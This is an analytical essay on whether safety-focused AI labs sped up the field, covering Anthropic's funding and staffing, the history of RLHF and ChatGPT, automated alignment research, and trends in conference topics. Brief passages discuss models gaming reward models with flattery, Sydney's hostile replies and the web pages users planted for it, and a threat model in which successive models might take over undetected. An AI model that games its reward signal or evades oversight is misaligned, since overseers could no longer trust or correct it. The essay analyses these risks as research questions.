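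The clearest test of how much the reputation can hurt Anthropic came in February 2026, when the company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. A court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Investors still more than doubled the company's valuation between February and May. They may have admired the refusal or been responding to revenue, which more than tripled over the same months.

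### Famous founders with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after its launch, at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. It had no revenue, so it looks like the best evidence that a safety mission can raise money, but the fame of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever may also have attracted investors. He is one of the best-known scientists in AI. He helped create AlexNet, the program whose success at recognising images in 2012 started the modern boom, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built the GPT models. To separate the effect of the mission from the effect of his fame, we need to compare the company with others whose founders are about as famous but have a different mission.

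Yann LeCun is the most useful comparison. He is at least as eminent as Sutskever, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and thinks language models are a dead end. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is developing "world models", systems that learn to predict how physical situations change. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, or about $4.5 billion after it. Safe Superintelligence's first round raised almost the same sum at almost the same valuation.

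Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 to build AI that people can adapt and work with. The company does some safety work but doesn't present AI's dangers as its main reason for existing. It raised $2 billion that summer, at a valuation of $12 billion, before releasing anything.

So a famous founder could raise a billion dollars or more without a product, whether the mission was safety, collaboration or proving the rest of the industry wrong. Investors may still have paid a premium for safety. Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion in its second round, well above Thinking Machines at $12 billion. LeCun was also raising money 18 months after Sutskever's first round, when investors were paying more for AI companies generally. On the other hand, he was asking them to bet against the approach everyone else was using, which should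 have lowered his company's valuation. Three companies are too few to separate these effects.

Organizations well known for worrying about AI but not for building it have raised much less. MIRI, for example, has operated on a few million dollars a year. It is a charity and offers no return, so the comparison is rough, but investors have not sought out the people most worried about AI.

Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive. The company had originally planned to reach superintelligence before releasing anything, but that November Sutskever said it might release something earlier. Thinking Machines began selling Tinker, a service for customising other developers' open models, in October 2025. Two of its co-founders left for OpenAI in January 2026. When AMI Labs launched, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, described it as a long research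 project that would not have revenue within months.

### Who joined and who left

The safety cause probably mattered more for hiring than for fundraising, because few people could do the work and most of them could choose their employer. 80,000 Hours has listed vacancies at the labs on its job board for years, sending them a stream of people who might otherwise have stayed in universities or worked elsewhere. In 2024, after critics asked it to remove OpenAI, it kept the company on the board but limited the listings to safety and security posts.

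Even the most safety-minded recruits were often enthusiastic about scaling. According to Guo and colleagues, 14 other researchers eventually followed Amodei from OpenAI to Anthropic. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that scaling alone would not give them good values. People who held only the second belief had less reason to join a company that needed to train large models.

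The best figures on where staff went come from the 2025 *State of Talent Report* by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology. The report found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it hired two years earlier, compared with 67% at OpenAI. This fits the idea that a good reputation attracts people, but a small, fast-growing company will usually gain staff from larger ones, and SignalFire itself pointed to the freedom Anthropic gave its staff and to Claude's popularity among programmers.

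In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Amodei said that many of his staff had turned Meta down and that he would not match the offers. Loyalty to the mission is one explanation, but these employees also owned shares in a company whose valuation tripled between March and September of that year, so staying was not obviously a sacrifice.

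As Anthropic grew, it could rely less on people who came for the cause. Its staff grew from about 40 in early 2022 to about 950 in November 2024. Amodei said then that the company was focusing on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. Dubach puts the number of staff at roughly 2,500 by late 2025. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people in the world were working directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even if Anthropic had hired all of them, they would have made up less than a sixth of its staff in late 2025.

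People who resign over safety provide some of the most direct evidence of why they joined. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. According to The State of AI, an industry newsletter, he told the Wall Street Journal that he had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. He thought the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Zarkesh had left a few months earlier with similar worries. In February, Mrinank Sharma, described in *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) as Anthropic's head of AI safety, resigned because he could not reconcile his work with his values.

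Three resignations are weak evidence of what thousands of employees think, and people who resign in public probably care more than most. What they do next may matter more than how many of them there are. Earlier departures created competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, or strengthened existing ones. Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", joined Anthropic within weeks. Schulman followed that August to concentrate on alignment and left for Thinking Machines six months later. Coxon instead urged other researchers to think twice about their work and to use the moment to "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

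### How believers' money led to everyone else's

The donors gave only a tiny share of the money, so critics of the labs need to explain how one stage led to the next. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, and the first two rounds made up 0.5% of that. The most likely explanation is that people who care about the outcome will fund a project at odds that would deter an ordinary investor. Their money pays for a model, which other investors can judge without sharing the cause or trusting the lab. Those investors then put in far more than the donors could.

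OpenAI's record supports each step. Donors paid its researchers for more than three years, the researchers built GPT-2, an enlarged GPT-2 won over Gates, and Microsoft's money and computers made GPT-3 possible. Even in OpenAI's case, it is conjecture that these steps depended on donors who feared AI. Some of its backers had business reasons to support a rival to Google, and they might have paid for the same research under a different stated mission.

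At Anthropic the order of events fits, but the cause is harder to establish. The company trained the first Claude around the time it announced Bankman-Fried's round, so the $124 million from the year before may have covered much of the cost. That earlier round is the one other investors could most plausibly have supplied. Bankman-Fried's money let Anthropic expand before ChatGPT drew investors to language models. If Anthropic had waited for investment from Google or Spark instead, a reasonable guess is that it would have lost eight months to a year. The whole field would have lost less, since OpenAI and Google were developing their own models.

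Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with no fear of AI, backed two of the newer companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, before either had shown anything. In effect, it relied on the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. The believers may have been necessary around 2015, but by 2024 a researcher with the right record no longer needed them.

Investors who don't share the cause could also change what a lab does, although at Anthropic they can't easily do so by voting. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

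The company's spending plans may constrain it more. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. That is 11 years of revenue at October's pace. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could still slow down, but it would have to pay these bills while its competitors kept selling newer models.

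## Whether a safety technique became the product: the case of human feedback

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, the product that set off the spending, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that came out of safety research. RLHF is the best-documented case of safety work becoming something companies could sell. OpenAI published the experiments, and Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, later explained his reasons for doing it and debated the results with critics.

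### How a model learns from comparisons

Trial-and-error training needs a score. A video game supplies one, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave these two tasks as examples and warned that a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. They instead had people compare two samples of behaviour, and trained a second network to infer the score from the choices.

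OpenAI later applied this to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT's training set for it had about 13,000 prompts.
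2. Contractors rank four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns scores into predictions about people's choices:

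chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with chess ratings, where the gap is used to predict who will win. Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The formula gives 4.48 ÷ (4.48 + 1.65), so the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73%. If the contractor chooses A, training widens the gap a little. If the contractor chooses B, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong because the prediction was further off.

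The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so a language model that chases its scores too hard will find answers that score well and that people dislike. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

training score = reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. If β is 0.1 and training makes answer A 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.30, which reduces A's score from 1.50 to 1.20. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 2.0 to an answer full of flattery that the original model would almost never have written. Making that answer a million times as likely would reduce its score by 1.38, to 0.62, so the sensible answer A would still score higher.

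### From a backflip to ChatGPT

The 2017 team included Christiano and Amodei from OpenAI and Leike and Legg from DeepMind. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and usually chose between them in three to five seconds. They needed to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

The project was meant to achieve that low cost. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper problems he expected, such as people being unable to judge the consequences of what an AI does, or an AI behaving well until it could do serious damage. He wanted to remove the practical objection so that more people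 would work on those problems. But companies that wanted models to do what customers asked faced the same objection. The 2017 paper presents the method as a response to worries about misaligned AI, and also suggests that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

Christiano and Alec Radford, who went on to create the first GPT model, tried the method on an older type of language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018. It finished its first language project the next year, after building a lot of the software needed to work with large models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team wrote a follow-up paper on summarising text. He says that work developed the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

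This summarisation paper was the one Yudkowsky welcomed. He praised the team for measuring where the method broke down, and he could do so while still thinking the method a poor basis for safety.

Some of the team then applied the method to OpenAI's products, and this effort became InstructGPT. ChatGPT used techniques from InstructGPT and much of the code from WebGPT, the browsing model that Schulman had presented as alignment work. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes a researcher from that team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the human feedback, and OpenAI dropped the unreliable browsing.

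DeepMind and Anthropic were doing much the same. Irving led the development of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with RLHF, and lessons from it later informed Gemini. Hassabis had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy, but he came to think that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". After its first paper on assistants, Anthropic published one on training them with RLHF, then began replacing some of the human judgements with AI judgements.

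Three labs reached the same kind of assistant within about a year, but this is weak evidence that the method was inevitable. Irving and Anthropic's founders had brought their experience from OpenAI, so the three projects look more like one research programme that had spread to three companies. Work from outside the group is better evidence. The 2017 paper cites a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and by 2019 other researchers had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems, though they had not applied it to a model as large as GPT-3.

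### What InstructGPT showed

OpenAI used human feedback to fine-tune InstructGPT. Its contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger at 175 billion parameters.

One published example helps explain how that could happen. The researchers showed both systems a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper. The largest InstructGPT model explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and on the internet a question is often followed by something other than a helpful answer. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the difference. GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks if users worded their requests carefully, so RLHF seems to have mainly made the model's existing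 abilities easier to use.

The evaluation used prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. About 40 contractors, screened for how well they recognised sensitive or harmful content, had supplied the training data, and contractors also judged the results. With both models at 175 billion parameters, the judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples to prompt it to follow instructions. Careful prompting could therefore close part of the gap, but most of ChatGPT's future users would not learn to do it.

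According to Ngo, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes thinks the result was probably overfitted to the contractors, because the model was trained on the judges' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and hired a second group of contractors, who produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. The researchers also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

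The second group's ratings rule out a model that had merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but the model may still have learned what paid contractors like, since the second group came from the same suppliers and also judged answers to other people's questions. A customer who needs the answer might care less about a polite tone and more about whether the code runs. Ngo first replied that the hundredfold difference was large enough to survive a correction, but later conceded that overfitting could plausibly bring the number "a long way down".

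The effect on safety was mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased. The researchers prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm during training, and they acknowledged that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. The method made the model better at doing what its user wanted, which is closer to improving a product than to preventing misuse.

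The method also took little computing power. By the paper's figures, reinforcement learning for the largest model used about 1.6% as much as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. Cost also mattered for safety, because companies may refuse to adopt a method that is expensive or makes a model worse. RLHF did at first lower InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, but the team recovered most of it by mixing in some of the original next-word training. However, a safety method that every competitor will want to adopt is, almost by definition, one that helps them sell their models.

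### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income. He thought training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other rough fixes could handle the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this because he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

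Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, and that the public noticed ChatGPT because it was a conversational assistant, anyone could use it easily, and most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues instead of human feedback.

To refute Christiano, Ngo cites the finding that the small InstructGPT model outperformed the large GPT-3, adding in brackets that the large model had supervised fine-tuning. But Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3, which had not been trained on any of their human data. The result therefore shows the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning, while Christiano's claim is about what imitation alone could have achieved.

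In the same paper, InstructGPT beat a model of the same size trained only by imitation in about 73% of comparisons. Under the preference formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.0 points, and the 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to about 1.73. If such gaps add up, imitation accounted for about two-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3 and reinforcement learning for about three-fifths. This is a rough estimate, and a company that spent more on good dialogues might have done better with imitation. Still, it is hard to say that imitation did "nearly as well" when it lost almost three comparisons in four.

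The two sides also disagreed over how much human feedback had improved actual products. Christiano compared two models that OpenAI rented to developers in 2022, one trained by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, and said the difference was modest. But other commenters noted that the first model had learned to imitate answers that people had rated highly, so it already benefited from human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

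Habryka's example was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that alarmed users in early 2023 with its hostile replies. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". He relied on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had built it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had used RLHF but done it badly, because Sydney often repeated itself and earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

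A third commenter suggested that RLHF might barely improve a model's good answers but prevent many bad ones, which would matter greatly to a company deciding whether to release the model. InstructGPT's toxicity tests give this idea little support. The model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, though judges also liked its answers least, perhaps because they tended to be very short.

In their exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka were closer on the size of RLHF's effect than their argument suggests. Habryka valued ChatGPT's impact at about $10 billion of extra investment and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. When he explained that he was comparing this with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, Christiano was probably happy to agree. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks,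 while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. If at least half of Habryka's estimate is attributed to RLHF, its share is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Even Habryka's figure is far below the delay of at least a few years that Ellen suggests for a product like ChatGPT. The estimates measure different things, since a product can arrive years early and bring AGI forward by much less. But the two men also wrote before most of the money arrived. Anthropic alone raised $141 billion shortly before then or in the next few years, and if even a tenth of that followed from ChatGPT, the $10 billion estimate was too low. Habryka was already more worried about Google and Microsoft joining the race than about the money, and an estimate in dollars doesn't capture that well.

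Ngo also criticises Christiano's candour. Christiano co-authored the InstructGPT paper, yet his retrospective did not discuss the paper's main result and originally did not mention ChatGPT. Ngo says these omissions reduce his trust in Christiano's reasoning, whether or not the result holds up.

### What the early start bought

If RLHF was going to appear anyway, as Christiano believes, its inventors deserve less blame for the acceleration and less credit for the benefits. He argues that starting early was valuable because it let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. Debate and other proposals for supervising more capable systems use the same components as RLHF, and researchers can observe failures in working systems that they could otherwise only predict from theory. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* points out that researchers have been demonstrating such failures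 for years.

He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude, and most of the follow-up work didn't go well until models were much larger. He considers this the best argument against his impact, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models. He thinks the best case for real harm is that people motivated by safety helped train language models at all. That work is hard to separate from RLHF, since the RLHF team built software for large models and Amodei justified larger models partly by the need to give them feedback.

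Debate also illustrates Marks's reason for starting with the simple method. If debate had seemed to work, researchers would have needed to compare it with a simple RLHF model to find out whether the improvement came entirely from the human judgements used to train the debaters. Marks expects any progress on alignment to make models easier to sell, so for him, the fact that RLHF did this doesn't settle whether it was a mistake. He thinks developers still compete mainly on intelligence, with alignment second.

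In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) together. Marks now publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his safety research also makes models more commercially valuable. To publish it, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about accelerating competitors. A lab can now have a commercial reason to withhold a safety method from rivals who might also need it for safety.

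### Automated alignment research

Several labs now hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Marks describes the plan as a chain of models. Each one must fail to take over, and must also be useful and honest enough to help researchers make sure the same is true of the next. He thinks this has some chance of working, so small improvements in today's models matter a great deal. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it fails.

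Like RLHF, the plan brings a commercial benefit immediately, but its safety benefit depends on a later step. Ngo expects the next important bottleneck in capabilities to be methods for grading work that is hard to check. He thinks these methods will be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones. He adds that if labs had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they could easily have invented reasoning models in the process. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team calls the case for improving models' conceptual research "very tenuous" and wishes people would stop working on it.

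One of Christiano's defences of RLHF does not apply to automated alignment research. He argued that RLHF did not seem to increase the abilities most relevant to catastrophe, and sped up AI only indirectly by making it more useful. Automated alignment research could speed up AI directly, because a model that is good at it will probably be good at capabilities research too. Another of his defences is stronger here than it was for RLHF, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already using AI to improve AI, so many of the skills involved would arrive even if nobody worked on automating alignment.

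The value of such work therefore depends on whether it helps alignment enough to make up for its help to capabilities. Suppose dangerous AI requires 4,000 units of capabilities research, and that without AI assistance the field does 1,000 units of that research a year, along with 100 units of alignment research.

| Situation | Capabilities research speed | Alignment research speed | Years until dangerous AI | Total alignment research |
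|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 1× | 1× | 4 | 400 |
| AI assists mainly with capabilities | 2× | 1.5× | 2 | 300 |
| Labs also automate alignment research | 2.5× | 2.5× | 1.6 | 400 |

The second row is plausible because AI helps most with tasks whose results a computer can check. Marks accepts that it helps much less with tasks such as investigating an AI's behaviour and writing an accurate report. If labs are heading for the second row anyway, automating alignment research could be worthwhile even though it also speeds up capabilities. But if the work raised capabilities research to 4× instead of 2.5×, dangerous AI would arrive after one year, and the total would be only 250.

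Researchers can partly check for this kind of spillover by measuring how closely scores on a safety test rise with general capabilities. *Safetywashing* found a close correlation for about half of the safety tests it examined, according to a comment on *What just happened?* by one of its authors. These included tests of how well models matched human preferences. The author recommends that researchers publish this correlation for any new safety test. A high correlation doesn't prove that working on the test speeds up capabilities, but it suggests that ordinary progress would have improved the score anyway.

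The table also counts a unit of alignment research as equally useful whenever it happens and whoever does it. AI agents will not make some of what safety requires go 2.5 times as fast. Legislators still have to agree on a law, and people still have to decide whether to trust what the agents report, but in the third row they have 1.6 years to do this instead of four.

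## Whether research topics across the field shifted

University researchers can follow the labs' lead even though they don't compete with them for customers. If a lab's success influences what these researchers study, some should have dropped other problems and taken up the lab's approach. We can look for this shift in the papers that the main AI conferences accept each year.

### Language models took over after ChatGPT, not after GPT-3

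Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences were also growing fast, but these papers' share of the total still rose, from under 4% in 2022 to about 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025.

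Other trends change more when measured as a share of all papers. Papers on reinforcement learning increased almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025, but the total number of conference papers grew about eightfold, so the topic's share only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%.

The timing is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's early results redirected academic research. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and language models were still a minor topic at these conferences two years later. Scaling laws took even longer to catch on, with only 10 papers in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 63 in 2025. Ngo may be right that OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws made AGI seem plausible to academics, but few academics built research on it until much later. ChatGPT's release fits the timing better, but it can't explain the whole rise in language model papers, because two of the five conferences had already closed submissions for 2023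 when it came out.

Some of the growth reflects a change in terminology. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the label "large language models" went from 5 papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while the older term "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 and then declined. The broader count, which includes both terms, still rose more than tenfold in three years, so most of the shift is real. Older topics lost ground. Neural machine translation, for example, peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

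### Companies and narrowing before ChatGPT

Technology companies had already been gaining influence over language research for years. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched 78,187 language-processing papers for authors who worked at one of the 100 largest listed technology companies. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. The count excludes OpenAI because it wasn't listed on a stock exchange. Much of the growth came from Baidu, Meta and Salesforce, none of which was founded to make AI safe.

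Employment is only one way a company can influence what people study. Abdalla and colleagues also looked up the careers of 681 authors from the 2022 ACL conference. Among those with information online, 66% of the faculty had received money from industry, and 74% of the students had held a company scholarship or internship.

Companies have an even larger share of the biggest models. Their share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023). Cost is the obvious reason. According to *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024), training a large model costs about as much as an American university in the top 15% spends on all its research in a year, and roughly a hundred times the median university's annual research budget. Academics who wanted to study the largest models therefore had to study ones that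 companies had built.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, asked whether the field was putting too much of its effort into one approach. They used an algorithm to sort AI preprints posted up to August 2020 into topics, by finding words that tend to occur together, and then measured how evenly the research was spread. One of their measures squares each topic's share and adds up the results:

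concentration = (share of topic 1)² + (share of topic 2)² + …

With ten equal topics, the result is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one topic takes half the research and the other nine divide the rest equally, it rises to about 0.28.

By this measure and a related one, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying in 2017. GPT-3 can't have caused diversification to stop, because it came out three years later. Research involving companies was narrower than the rest. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error for single organisations were wide. Famous universities may have been concentrating on much the same topics as the companies.

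A more recent comparison suggests that the trend continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much terminology differs between scientific papers. Computer science papers have been growing more alike, continuing an established pattern of concentration in areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, though researchers there could use the same chatbots. The health and life sciences also became less diverse, and did so faster after 2022, so AI isn't the only field that is narrowing. Much of the similarity between papers also comes from their format rather than their subject.

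### The lab's signal, the method's success or cheap access

Researchers could have moved to language models because they were following a respected lab, because the method worked, or because the models had become cheap and easy to use. Each would increase the number of papers on language models, so counting papers can't show which one caused the shift.

The timing is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's signal was enough by itself to shift research topics. GPT-3 came from a well-known lab, but for many researchers it didn't yet work better than what they had. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) points out that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when it saw only a few examples of each task. RoBERTa, a much smaller model with extra training for the tasks, scored 84.6. A researcher with enough training data for a problem could reasonably ignore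 GPT-3. By the spring of 2023, the models were much better, ChatGPT was free, and Meta had given researchers a model, LLaMA, that they could run themselves. The timing can't separate the effect of the models' success from the effect of access to them, because both arrived within a few months.

Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, appeared in about 128 papers in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. That sixteenfold rise is steeper than the one for language models. The 2020 paper that started it came from researchers at Berkeley, and anyone has been able to download a good diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, since August 2022. A topic can evidently become prominent at conferences without a safety-focused lab behind it, if the method works and is widely available. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 also used diffusion and attracted a lot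 of attention.

A better test would compare groups of researchers who saw the same results but had different access to the models. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, for example, though researchers there read its papers. The calculation would be:

effect of access = change with cheap access − change without it

Suppose the share of papers about language models rose from 4% to 19% at universities with cheap access, and from 4% to 13% at similar universities without it. The shares rose by 15 and 9 percentage points, so access would explain about 6 of the 15. In practice, Chinese researchers could also use Chinese models, which would make the effect of access look smaller than it was.

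The other 9 points would still combine the effects of the lab's signal and the method's success. To separate them, we would need to find two groups of different standing that published similar results at about the same time, then count who took up each result. Baidu's and OpenAI's papers on scaling come close, but they appeared more than two years apart. Studies of the field's topics mostly describe what changed and don't attempt this kind of comparison.

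### Critics of hype and narrowing

Many of the scholars who object to the rush into language models aren't worried about extinction. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known objection, published by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, deals with the ethical risks of the large language models that Google and other companies were building. Klinger and colleagues quote its warning that researchers "pour effort away from directions requiring less resources". They also link Google's opposition to the paper to the dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the company's leading ethics researchers. The shift in effort that Bender and Gebru described came from large models in general, and Google was at least as responsible for it as OpenAI.

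In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that hype draws research effort towards some directions and away from others. She defines hype as claims about AI that neither evidence nor rigorous theory supports, and says researchers exaggerate how fast and how original their work is because investors expect quick results. For example, DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, described the program as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the games had built it. Thais also counts the expectation that AGI is near as hype. On that view, a lab that warns the public about AGI is promoting the technology, even if the warning is sincere.

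Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis come closest to describing a guiding-star effect. They think researchers treat a few institutions as pioneers and praise their work in advance because of where it comes from. They also think that anyone who opts out of the competition for higher test scores loses publications, citations and job offers. Their evidence supports only part of this. They counted the experimental results in the tables of each year's 50 most-cited papers and found that the number had risen sharply, to between 100 and 300 in most recent papers. The increase shows how much researchers value measured performance, but it doesn't show that they defer to famous names, and it suggests that they don't trust those names completely.

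The best reply to these critics is that researchers moved to language models because the method worked. Translation, summarising and question answering had each needed a specialised system, and then one model could do all three. Rogers and Luccioni, who want the field to keep working on a wider range of approaches, accept that the focus on language models is understandable. They also argued in 2024 that people overstated how robust the models were. Models have improved so much since then that the switch looks wiser now than it did at the time.

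Klinger and colleagues argue that a field can concentrate too heavily on one method even if that method works. They draw on economic models in which each researcher gains by joining the leading approach, although everyone would be better off if a few people kept working on an alternative. Suppose 100 researchers all think the leading approach has a 90% chance of remaining the best. Each of them does better by joining it, so all 100 do, and nobody is working on the alternative if it turns out to be better. Deep learning benefited from people who hadn't followed the majority. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, decades before computers were fast enough to make them useful.

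Even if the reply is right, the labs may still have influenced the field. If researchers moved because language models worked, someone had to show them that the models worked, and OpenAI did much of that. But Google or Meta could have had the same influence with the same demonstration, so this is no reason to think that OpenAI's concern about safety made academics more willing to follow.

### Safety research grew too

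Labs might also draw people into safety research, and the number of papers on it has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Their share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%.

The size of the increase depends heavily on what counts as safety. One estimate is a fourfold rise in two years, and another is a rise of a third in three years. The smaller estimate comes from *Brainrot* (2026), which covers research on generative AI at leading conferences and reports that safety rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, and classified 2,874 as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics. When Silva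 compared their classification with Silva's own, only 27% of the papers they had called safety met Silva's definition. Most of the others were about making ordinary models reliable, or were general machine learning.

Silva deliberately took a narrow definition of safety from developers' own safety frameworks and from research agendas, including one by Anthropic, so the steep rise is in research that matches the labs' idea of safety. We would expect such a rise if the labs were setting the agenda, but also if millions of people had started using chatbots and researchers could suddenly see for themselves how the models went wrong.

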